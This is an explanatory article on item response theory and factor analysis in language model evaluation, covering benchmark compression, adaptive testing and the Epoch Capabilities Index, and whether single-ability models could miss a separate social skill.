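# Item response theory in language model evaluation, and whether it can detect a separate social ability

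## How item response theory infers ability from answers

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability from the pattern of their right and wrong answers. It comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational measurement, and testing organisations use it to build and score exams such as the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT. Since about 2016 researchers have also applied it to AI systems, and more recently to large language models. In that setting the language model is the test-taker, and the exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models.

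An item is one question or task in a test. When evaluators give the same items to many language models, they can record the results in a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, where 1 means the model passed and 0 means it failed. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, opens with a matrix of 100 language models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Most evaluators would average each row and rank the models by their percentages, which loses the information about which items each model passed.

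A percentage also depends as much on the questions as on the model. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, showed this with a neural network that judged whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it, or left it open. They sorted the sentence pairs by how far five human annotators had agreed on the answer, assuming that pairs with a dissenter are harder. On pairs where the first sentence left the second open, the network scored 88% when the annotators had been unanimous and 83% when one had dissented. Its estimated ability hardly changed, at 0.42 on the easier set and 0.44 on the harder one. (The percentages cover a larger pool of pairs than the ability estimates, so the comparison illustrates the point but doesn't test it cleanly.) A high percentage can also accompany a low ability estimate. On the easy pairs where the first sentence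 implied the second, the network scored 96.5%, but because nearly everyone passes those items, its estimated ability was −0.13, slightly below the average of the crowd workers who had taken the same test.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Behind the percentage, IRT puts a quantity that nobody observes directly. This is the latent ability of a language model, written θ (theta), which a statistician infers from the answers. Each item gets a number on the same scale, its difficulty b. The simplest IRT model turns the gap between the two into a probability of passing:

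P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability θ equals difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises towards 1 as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards 0 as ability drops below it, following an S-shaped logistic curve. This is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published a book on it in 1960.

Items differ in more than difficulty. Some separate strong models from weak ones sharply, while on others weak models do almost as well as strong ones. The two-parameter logistic model therefore gives each item a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

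P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A language model with θ = 1 answers two items that both have a = 1.5. For the easier item, with b = 0, the product a(θ − b) is 1.5 and the model passes with probability 0.82. For the harder item, with b = 2, the product is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. If a were only 0.5 for both items, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, and a pass or a fail would be much weaker evidence about θ.

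Suppose two tests each have 100 of these items. The easy test has 90 easier items and 10 harder ones, and the hard test has 10 easier items and 90 harder ones. The model with θ = 1 can expect to score about 75% on the easy test and 25% on the hard one. A weaker model with θ = 0 passes an easier item half the time and a harder one about one time in twenty, so it can expect 45% on the easy test. Someone who compared that score with the stronger model's 25% on the hard test would rank the weaker model higher, although neither model's ability has changed.

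Multiple-choice items need a further correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some of them right. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the guessing parameter:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four answer options, c should be near 0.25, and the two probabilities in the example rise from 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.86 and 0.39. The chance of passing at θ = b becomes 0.625 rather than 0.5, which is why definitions of difficulty refer to an even chance "when guessing is ignored". Some researchers also cap the chance of passing below 1 for items that even the best model may fail because the answer key is wrong.

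The number of these parameters needed to fit the data varies. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared the variants on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. They rejected equal discrimination on every benchmark, and the a values differed roughly tenfold within each one. A guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, and only by the more lenient of two statistical criteria. The models wrote free answers instead of picking from options, so there was little to guess.

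Truong and Koyejo prove that, under the Rasch model, the total number of passes contains all the information about θ in the answers. Under the two-parameter model, that information is in the sum of the a values of the passed items. Two language models with 60 passes each can therefore get different ability estimates if one passed more discriminating items. Among the crowd workers studied by Lalor and colleagues, people with equal totals got different ability estimates, and some people ranked below others who had fewer right answers.

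### Estimating everything at once

θ, a and b are all unknown beforehand and must be estimated from the same table of zeros and ones. Judging how good a model is requires knowing how hard its items were, which in turn requires knowing how good the models were. Both can still be estimated because every model answers many items and many models answer every item.

Fitting the Rasch model starts with every ability θ and difficulty b at zero, which predicts a 0.5 probability of passing in every cell. If a model passed 70 of 100 items, where the prediction was 50, it is better than assumed, so its θ goes up. If only a few models passed an item, it is harder than assumed, so its b goes up. Each correction is proportional to the sum of the differences between observed and predicted answers, across a model's row or down an item's column. The new values give new predictions, and the cycle repeats until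 the observed answers are as probable as the formula can make them. The two-parameter model also adjusts a, raising it for items whose passes are concentrated among the abler models. Much software estimates the item parameters first, treating abilities as random draws from a bell curve and averaging over them, and then estimates each model's θ.

The answers determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually the group's average ability. A θ of 1 then typically means one standard deviation above that average. Lalor and colleagues used a group of crowd workers. In most later work the group is whatever set of language models the researchers happened to test, which Truong and Koyejo call an arbitrary population. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that with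 a small, constantly changing set of systems, difficulties may shift too often to be useful. This problem is most serious when comparing difficulties across years. Comparisons between models within a single matrix are safer.

A second problem with small groups is that an item may happen to split the tested models perfectly, with all the stronger ones passing and all the weaker ones failing. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimate of *a* grows without limit. To measure the effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the same items again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, or 68% when the researchers added a statistical penalty on extreme values. Human testing rarely has this problem.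 Lalor and colleagues had almost 1,000 people for each set of 90 items, whereas Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, had 12 language models for 41,871 items.

Under the Rasch model, if one language model's ability is 1 higher than another's, its odds of passing are 2.7 times as high on any item, easy or hard. Evaluators can therefore compare models that answered different questions, provided the items already have parameters on a common scale. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT for AI partly for this reason. The same property makes adaptive testing possible, in which each item is chosen based on the answers so far.

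### What the method takes for granted

The models above rest on three assumptions: one ability lies behind all the answers, the answers are independent of one another once that ability is fixed, and the chance of passing rises with ability.

Researchers can fairly easily check whether success on each item rises with ability. Lalor and colleagues plotted the observed curve for each sentence pair and removed a pair about a man on stilts because its curve did not rise steadily. In 2021, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues allowed negative discrimination values in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* so that they could find items that better systems fail more often. The most negative value in a reading-comprehension benchmark was for a question about why demand for rentals had decreased. The answer key gave "demand for higher quality housing increased", and the researchers took the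 negative value as a sign of an annotation error.

Item response theory assumes that answers to different items are independent among models of equal ability, so that passing one item makes passing another no more likely. Across models of different abilities, answers are correlated because strong models tend to pass both items and weak models tend to fail both, and the theory assumes that θ accounts for all of this correlation. Ten questions about one passage can violate this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage fails several of them together, whatever its ability. A second ability that some of the items require produces the same kind of extra correlation. Statisticians look for it in the residuals, the parts of the answers that the fitted statistical model does not predict.

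The formula itself assumes a single ability, so a one-ability model returns one number per language model from any matrix of answers, whether the items draw on one ability or five. Before fitting a model, Lalor and colleagues examined the correlations among their items. These suggested three abilities, one for each kind of sentence relation, so they built a separate scale for each. They dropped the harder "implies" pairs because a one-ability model did not fit them and a two-ability model made no sense.

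*Lost in Benchmarks?* estimates one ability for each model across 11 benchmarks that range from mathematics and code to general knowledge. It cites earlier work for the view that the one-ability assumption generally holds for language models. The assumption may well hold, but the resulting single ranking cannot be evidence for it, because estimating one ability per model always produces a single ranking.

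### Factor analysis

Checking how many abilities a set of tests calls for is the job of factor analysis, a close relative of IRT that psychologists developed for whole test scores. It starts from the correlations among the tests and tries to explain them by a few latent variables, called factors. In the linear version, each test score is a weighted sum of factors plus something specific to that test:

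score = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + specific part

The weights λ are called loadings. If there is only one factor and all the variables are standardized, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If several tests of the same kind correlated with each other more strongly than the single factor predicts, for example at 0.75 instead of 0.56, the analyst would have a reason to add another factor. A factor on which nearly all the tests load positively is called a general factor. The best-known example is g, or general intelligence, which psychologists place at the top of their hierarchy of human abilities.

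Item response theory and factor analysis are nearly the same method. In the two-parameter model, the term a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab, which is a loading times a factor plus a constant. The logistic curve turns this sum into a probability. The discrimination a is thus the item's loading on the single factor θ. Giving each item several loadings produces IRT models with several abilities.

Neither method can establish what a factor is. A latent ability is a hypothesis about a common cause, and different causes can fit the same data. *Validity*, a chapter in the web edition of the Stanford textbook, gives an example in which four tests fall into two pairs and all four correlate positively. There may be two correlated abilities, or one general ability that affects all four tests plus a smaller specific ability for each pair. Both accounts can imply exactly the same correlations, so researchers need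 other evidence to decide between them, such as how the scores change when they change a model's training.

### From exams to AI

Lalor and colleagues believed in 2016 that they were the first to bring IRT into natural language processing. They estimated the difficulty of each item from people's answers, then scored the machine on the same scale. An ability of 0.42 is easy to interpret because it places the machine relative to people, but this assumes that the items measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

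A test that measures reasoning in people can measure something else in a program. *AI Evaluation* (2014), an early version of a review by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, describes a program of under 1,000 lines that two researchers wrote in 2003. It averaged about 96 across a dozen IQ tests, close to the human norm of 100. The researchers had written it for kinds of question they had already seen, and they insisted that it was not intelligent. A test of social understanding could have the same problem.

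Hernández-Orallo's review *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016) argued that AI researchers, who had mostly evaluated systems by the task each was built for, such as chess or translation, should also describe systems by their abilities. The 2014 version of the review defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability in this sense can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving a car. Few researchers shared this concern with abilities when each system did one thing. Language models attempt almost anything a user can type, so it is hard to avoid asking which abilities lie behind their answers.

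Rodriguez and colleagues then did without the human reference group. They estimated skills and difficulties jointly from the answers of 161 question-answering systems to 11,873 items, taken from the public leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. To compare this method with plain accuracy, they drew two non-overlapping samples of items and ranked the systems on each sample by both IRT and accuracy. The two IRT rankings agreed with each other better than the two accuracy rankings did, at every sample size and most clearly with few items. They call the gain modest. Almost all later work on language models also estimates the scale from the models' own answers.

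### What a social dimension would be

Most benchmarks in this research test knowledge, reading, mathematics or code. Working out what another person believes, negotiating with them and changing their mind seem to be a different kind of task. People who excel at one kind are not always good at the other, but language models may not differ from one another in the same way.

A social dimension would be a latent variable on which language models differ in social tasks even when their general capability is equal. It exists if, among models with the same θ on everything else, some consistently pass social items that others fail, across several different tests of social skill. If passes and fails among those models are random, there is no social dimension, even if the items look social. Models could be very good at handling people and still show no such dimension if their social skill rose together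 with their other abilities.

Two tasks can make very different demands even when the abilities they require tend to rise together across models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate items on 18 separate scales, including one for mind modelling and social cognition. In their example, a classic puzzle about false beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. The puzzle may rate 4 on the social scale, where the top band is "5 or above", and 0 on quantitative reasoning. Yet when the researchers profiled 15 language models, those that reason at length before answering did better on both the social scale and quantitative and logical reasoning.

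An evaluator might use a general capability score to decide which models need close scrutiny. If social skill follows general capability, the score will flag persuasive models along with other capable ones. If it does not, a model that is poor at code and mathematics might still be able to influence people, and the score would not flag it. Whether any such model exists is an empirical question. Even if one does, methods that start from a response matrix might not detect it, because the choice of items and the assumption of a single ability could hide it.

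## Shortening benchmarks to their most informative questions

Running a full benchmark on a large model is expensive. Putting one language model through HELM, a broad suite of language tasks, takes more than 4,000 hours of processor time or more than $10,000 in fees, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Developers also test the same model repeatedly during training to see whether it is still improving. Benchmark compression reduces the expense by having the new model answer a small number of well-chosen items, from which the evaluator infers its score on the full benchmark.

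Most compression methods are designed to keep the informative items and drop the rest. Whether a method keeps a social item depends on how it defines information.

### From the full benchmark to a short test

Shortening a benchmark requires a response matrix from models already tested on every item. The evaluator calibrates the items by estimating each one's difficulty b and discrimination a from this matrix, then chooses a small subset. The new model answers only that subset. Holding a and b fixed, the evaluator finds the ability θ that makes the model's passes and fails most probable. This θ gives the probability that the model would pass each remaining item, and adding these probabilities to the number of observed passes gives the predicted full score.

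Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the new model passes 70 of the 100 it answers. If the IRT formula gives probabilities of passing the other 900 items that sum to 540, the predicted score is (70 + 540) / 1,000, or 61%. The prediction is lower than 70% because the item parameters account for the chosen items being easier than the rest.

Maia Polo and colleagues tried this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models on six benchmarks with about 29,000 items in total. The benchmarks cover science questions (ARC), school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday common sense (HellaSwag), academic and professional knowledge (MMLU), resistance to popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). Using results for 395 models, they calibrated on three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. With 100 items per benchmark, the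 predictions were within about 2 percentage points of the true scores on average. For MMLU, this meant using 100 items instead of 14,000, and the average error stayed just under 2 points when the held-back models were the most recent.

tinyBenchmarks gives each language model 2, 5, 10 or 15 ability scores, using whichever number best predicts held-out answers, and gives each item a weight on every ability. It then groups items with similar weights and difficulty into clusters, rather than ranking them by how informative they are. It keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster and counts it in proportion to the cluster's size, so an item from a cluster containing 3% of the benchmark counts for 3% of the score. The final estimate combines this weighted score with the IRT prediction.

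One of their checks comes fairly close to testing a model with an unusual social talent. They collected 40 models that developers had specialised for fields such as code, biology or finance, which should make them strong in some MMLU subjects and weak in others. A simpler method, which clustered items by which models had answered them correctly, did noticeably worse on these models than on ordinary ones. The clusters based on IRT weights lost only a little accuracy. A short test can therefore still work for models with uneven abilities, at least when the calibration data already contain similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. The researchers expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions while answering complicated ones.

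### Fisher information

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, chose items by a more classical rule. Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about θ by its Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that a model with ability θ passes the item. The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half. An item that a model is almost certain to pass, or almost certain to fail, reveals little about it because the answer is known in advance.

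An item with a = 2 has information 4 × 0.25 = 1 at its own difficulty, where θ = b and P = 0.5. An item with a = 0.5 has 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 at its own difficulty, one sixteenth as much. Information adds up across items, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of θ can't be smaller than 1 divided by the total. To get a standard error of 0.25 for θ, an evaluator needs a total of 16, which takes 16 items with a = 2 or 256 items with a = 0.5.

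A sharp item is more informative than a flat one only near its difficulty. For a model whose ability θ is 3 above the difficulty b, the sharp item has information of about 0.01 and the flat one about 0.04, because the model is nearly certain to pass the sharp one. A test for models of every level therefore needs sharp items at many difficulties.

Kipnis and colleagues built this requirement into their selection. They gathered results for more than 5,000 models on the same six leaderboard benchmarks. They removed items that over 95% of models passed, items on which models' scores hardly varied, and items whose correlation with the benchmark's total score was about zero. They drew random subsets of the remaining items in each benchmark, kept the 350-item subset that best predicted the full score, and fitted a one-ability model to it. They then divided the ability range into bands and took the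 item with the highest Fisher information in each band, provided that its information was above a threshold.

Selecting the most informative questions reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858, ranging from 93 for HellaSwag to 237 for GSM8K. Answers to those 858 questions predicted each benchmark's score with a typical error of 1.24 points and the average of all six with an error of 0.58 points. The best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size predicted the overall average with an error of 0.80 points. Much of the reduction is possible because the benchmarks are redundant, and choosing questions by information is moderately better than choosing them at random.

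The researchers fitted the one-ability model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model six ability estimates. In a factor analysis of these estimates, a single factor accounted for 79.3% of the variation. GSM8K had the lowest loading on this factor (0.77) and WinoGrande the highest (0.97).

Kipnis and colleagues object to the ability lists in the earlier work. They argue that a model with up to 15 abilities has far more parameters than can be estimated reliably from 395 language models, and that clustering can leave parts of the ability range poorly covered. They kept to one ability per benchmark partly because estimating several takes many more models for each item. Limited data is a sensible reason to use a simple model, but it doesn't establish whether the items in a benchmark really draw on one ability.

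### Choosing each question from the answers so far

A fixed short test gives the same items to a weak model and a strong one, although different items are informative about each. Adaptive testing, which some computerised exams for people use, picks the items during the test. It starts from a default estimate of θ, so the first item is always the same. After each answer, the program re-estimates θ and gives the model the remaining item with the most Fisher information at the new estimate. The next item is usually harder after a pass and easier after a fail. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

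Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to follow six language models through training. They calibrated the six leaderboard benchmarks on 102 other models, with one ability per benchmark, and tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each model they followed. They judged a short test by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to measure the same thing. With ten random items and plain accuracy, the prediction was off by 20 places on average. Scoring ten random items by IRT ability reduced the error to 14 places, and choosing the ten adaptively reduced it to 10. With 500 items, the three methods were within one place of each other.

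Adaptive selection helped most by reducing noise. A training curve measured with 100 random items fluctuated about three times as much as one measured with 100 adaptive items, and scoring the random items by IRT barely smoothed it. The number of items needed for a given precision varied from around 20 early in one model's training to over 80 midway.

However, the item parameters go out of date. Items that no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so their estimated difficulties can't be used to rank them when testing a new, stronger model. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

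All these studies predict a new model's scores on benchmarks from which it has answered at least some items. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tried to predict scores on tasks that the new model had not attempted. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each trial they calibrated on 55 models and tested the other ten. After a new model had answered 16 adaptively chosen items, they predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 points. Dividing each item's information by its expected length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) reduced the number of tokens needed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

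The 112 tasks were new only to the model under test. The 55 calibration models had answered all of them, and the researchers used those answers to estimate the item parameters. The method can't predict performance on a kind of task for which nobody has earlier results.

Krumdick and colleagues fitted a model with three abilities: a general ability that affects every item, and two others whose weights vary by item. With several abilities, Fisher information becomes a matrix, so there is more than one way to define the "most informative" item. They chose the item that would most reduce uncertainty in their predictions across the target tasks. They expected this rule to favour general abilities, which help to predict many tasks at once. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in their data.

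The extra abilities still improved the predictions. With 16 items, the three-ability and one-ability versions had similar errors on average, but with 128 items the three-ability version was more accurate on every task. Even with 16 items, it was much more accurate for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics and the hardest to predict. A one-ability version cannot represent a language model that is better at mathematics than at everything else, and it would also be unable to represent one that is unusually good with people.

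### How selection removes a second ability

A benchmark might have 100 items, 95 that draw on general ability and 5 that draw on social ability, each with a high discrimination of 2 on the ability it draws on. A one-ability model fitted to all 100 will produce a θ that tracks general ability. If social ability is unrelated to general ability among the calibration models, models with high and low θ will pass the five social items about equally often, so the fitted discrimination and Fisher information of those items will be close to zero.

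Social items can still be dropped when social ability is partly correlated with general ability. If the correlation is 0.5, the social items get a fitted discrimination of about 0.7. Each then gives roughly an eighth of the information that a general item does, comparing each item at the ability level that matches its difficulty. An evaluator who keeps the 20 most informative items will probably drop all five social items, even though each measures social ability as well as any of the other 95 measures general ability.

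Selecting items on a single θ favours whatever ability most of them measure, so items that measure a less common ability are more likely to be dropped. This would also happen to a few mathematics items in a mostly social benchmark.

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) developed a much faster way to fit a one-ability model, tried it on benchmarks with up to 12,032 items and 2,211 language models, and proposed using near-zero discrimination to identify uninformative or redundant items. Their method does not allow negative discrimination values (a), so items that generally stronger models fail more often also tend to end up at zero. The researchers acknowledge that broad benchmarks may involve several abilities, and they leave a multidimensional version to future work. Until an evaluator has checked for a second ability,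 a discrimination of zero shows only that an item is uninformative about the first.

Kipnis and colleagues removed about 3,500 items, roughly one in eight, because they were nearly uncorrelated with the total score on the benchmark they came from. They kept items with negative correlations because these still help predict the total. Some of the removed items were probably just bad questions, but nobody knows how many depended on a different ability.

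This kind of selection has the benefit of removing bad questions. When Hofmann and colleagues checked their MMLU tests against a list of known labelling errors, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. But an item with a wrong answer key can have the same low discrimination as an item that measures something other than the main ability. An evaluator can tell them apart by checking the residuals, which should correlate among social items but not among items with unrelated errors.

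In one documented case, a single θ hid a real change. Before settling on one ability per benchmark, Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability to all six benchmarks at once. They then followed Amber-6.7B, whose accuracy on TruthfulQA is known to fall during training, and found that its estimated ability rose. The fitted model had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, and Amber was improving on those items. This case covers one language model and one benchmark, is reported in an appendix without detailed figures, and concerns truthfulness, which is not a social skill. But it shows that the problem can arise with real data, and that a benchmark can stay in the test while the part of it that differs from the others has little effect on the estimated ability.

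In the same study, allowing two to five abilities within each benchmark did not consistently improve the fit. This is some evidence that one ability is adequate for each of the six benchmarks. None of them was designed to measure how well a model deals with people, so the result is only weak evidence about whether one ability would be adequate for a benchmark that mixes social and other items.

### When a short test would keep a social score

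A builder of compressed benchmarks could fairly reply that the short versions are meant to reproduce the original's scores, and do so very well. If the original total hardly reflected social skill, the short version shouldn't either. The complaint would then be about which items the original included.

In the 100-item example, this reply is correct about the total. A model that does 40 points better on the five social items than its general ability predicts gains only 2 points overall. A short test without any social items would miss those 2 points, which is about the average error that Maia Polo and colleagues report for their short tests. Averaging over many tasks also hides large errors, since a miss of 30 points on one of 112 tasks adds less than 0.3 points to the mean error. A short test can therefore predict the total accurately and still completely miss an unusual social ability. Researchers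 can score the five social items separately if a model took the full benchmark, but not if it took only the short test, because it never answered them.

Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark would prevent most of this. If the suite included a social benchmark, its θ would depend on the social items, and the most informative items would be those that best separate socially strong models from weak ones. The designs of Kipnis and colleagues and of Hofmann and colleagues would both estimate ability this way. The social items would still need their own benchmark, because a few social questions inside a general benchmark would go through the same selection as before.

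The prediction step can bring the problem back in a milder form. Kipnis and colleagues used the results on all six benchmarks to predict each one, which lowered the average error from 1.6 to 1.24 points. This works because models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on the others. If a model's social ability doesn't fit that pattern, its predicted social score could end up too close to the level its other scores suggest. An evaluator looking for such models should estimate the social score from the social items alone, despite the slightly larger error.

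Another safeguard is a quota, a fixed number of items from each benchmark or subject. Maia Polo and colleagues kept 100 items per benchmark, and one of the methods they compared draws equal numbers at random from each subject within it. A quota guarantees that the test includes social items, but if the evaluator fills it with the social items that discriminate best on general ability, the result will resemble the Amber case. Choosing at random within the quota avoids this, and the results with random subsets suggest that it reduces precision only slightly.

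Methods that fit several abilities could keep a social one if the calibration models differ on it and enough items measure it. Clustering helps because items with similar weights can form their own cluster and keep their share of the score, although a very small group may be absorbed into a larger one. The method of Krumdick and colleagues selects items that predict performance on a set of target tasks, and their 112 targets were mostly academic. If the evaluator chose social tasks as targets, the same method would select items that predict performance on those. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did something similar for safety tests, using a small number of items to recover three separate abilities and an overall score.

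No selection rule can recover an ability that the item pool doesn't measure. The 163 tasks in WILD include some on sarcasm and on moral scenarios, but none that require a model to negotiate or persuade. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that their pool consists mainly of short tasks with clear answers, and that extended dialogue may require abilities the pool represents poorly.

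## Putting many benchmarks on one capability scale

Item response theory can also be applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Evaluators need this because few language models are tested on the same benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, and older models fail almost everything on the harder ones that replace them. If every benchmark is too easy for a 2026 model or too hard for a 2023 model, percentage scores can't show how much more capable the newer model is.

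Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to put all these models and benchmarks on one scale. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI, a research group that uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is a capability index, one number per language model estimated from many different benchmarks. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

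where C is the capability of the language model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, so this is the two-parameter model again, with C for θ, D for b and α for a. The left side is now the share of a benchmark's tasks that the model gets right, which should be 50% when capability equals difficulty.

Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as a sign of how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small rise in capability takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39%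 to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

A slope can also be shallow because the benchmark depends partly on a different ability, just as a social item has low discrimination in a mostly non-social test. The slope alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How shared benchmarks link models

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model has taken both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. The third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the old model. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above the third model's capability. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that difficulty. The new model is therefore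 4 units above the old one, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old one about 5% on the hard one.

With real data the slopes are unknown too, so both benchmarks need scores from several of the same models. Ho and colleagues estimate all the parameters together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on large parameter values. The computation takes a few seconds.

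The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing, and the average model had about seven. It excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because these do little to connect the rest of the data.

The accuracy of the link depends on the models that took both benchmarks. If the third model in the example scored 27% on the hard benchmark only because of a special talent for it, and would otherwise have scored 12%, the benchmark would really be 2 units above that model's ability, and the true gap between the old and new models would be 5 units. With many linking models, such errors tend to cancel out unless the models share the same talent. For example, if only one developer's models had taken a new social benchmark, high scores could mean that the benchmark was easy or that those models were good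 with people, and the fit could not separate the two explanations.

Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both roughly doubles its influence on the capability estimates, even though the models have answered no new questions.

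### The arbitrary scale

As with θ, the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the unit. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) the same, so the data can't determine the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores determine a straight-line conversion from raw values to index scores. For example, if the raw fit put the two models at 2.0 and 2.5, the conversion would multiply every raw value by 40 and add 50, so a model with a raw value of 3.0 would score 170. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

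Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. That depends on the logistic curve being the right shape. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, though it would probably keep the models in broadly the same order.

The scale also has no score that corresponds to human performance, as Epoch AI staff acknowledged in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch announcement. To give the numbers some meaning, Ho and colleagues express gains as multiples of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They also relate the numbers to time horizons, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate.

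### What one number predicts

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the METR time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had one, and kept the rest to check the fit. The R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) was 0.85. Eighteen single benchmarks had enough data for the same exercise, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, higher than the combined scale's, but with only about ten models.

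This match is good evidence that the scale carries over to results outside its own data. But the METR tasks are mostly software work, and both measures rise steadily as newer models appear, which produces a correlation even if they differ in other ways. The match is therefore only weak evidence of how well the scale would predict success in a negotiation.

Within the benchmark data, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These are strong results for a single number, but it still leaves sizeable differences between models unexplained. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.81 leaves residuals with a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Some of that is noise, and some may be specialisation.

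Ho and colleagues assume that one number captures a model's capabilities, though they acknowledge that this is "of course not the case". They wanted to see how well the simplest version of the method would work before trying anything more complicated.

Ho and colleagues sorted the residuals by developer and found signs of specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images.

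A social dimension would show up in these residuals if the same models scored higher than predicted on several social benchmarks. If they did so on only one, the cause might be specific to that test.

Ho and colleagues also left out models that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, since these would get unrepresentative capability estimates. That makes sense for measuring general progress. But these models include some of the clearest cases of specialisation, so an evaluator looking for models with unusual profiles would want to include at least some of them.

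### The index in late 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty ranges and to compare models directly. The new method estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, instead of a single best value. It also gives each benchmark its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

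Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record by this method at 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. They put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change of method moved scores by only about 1 point on average.

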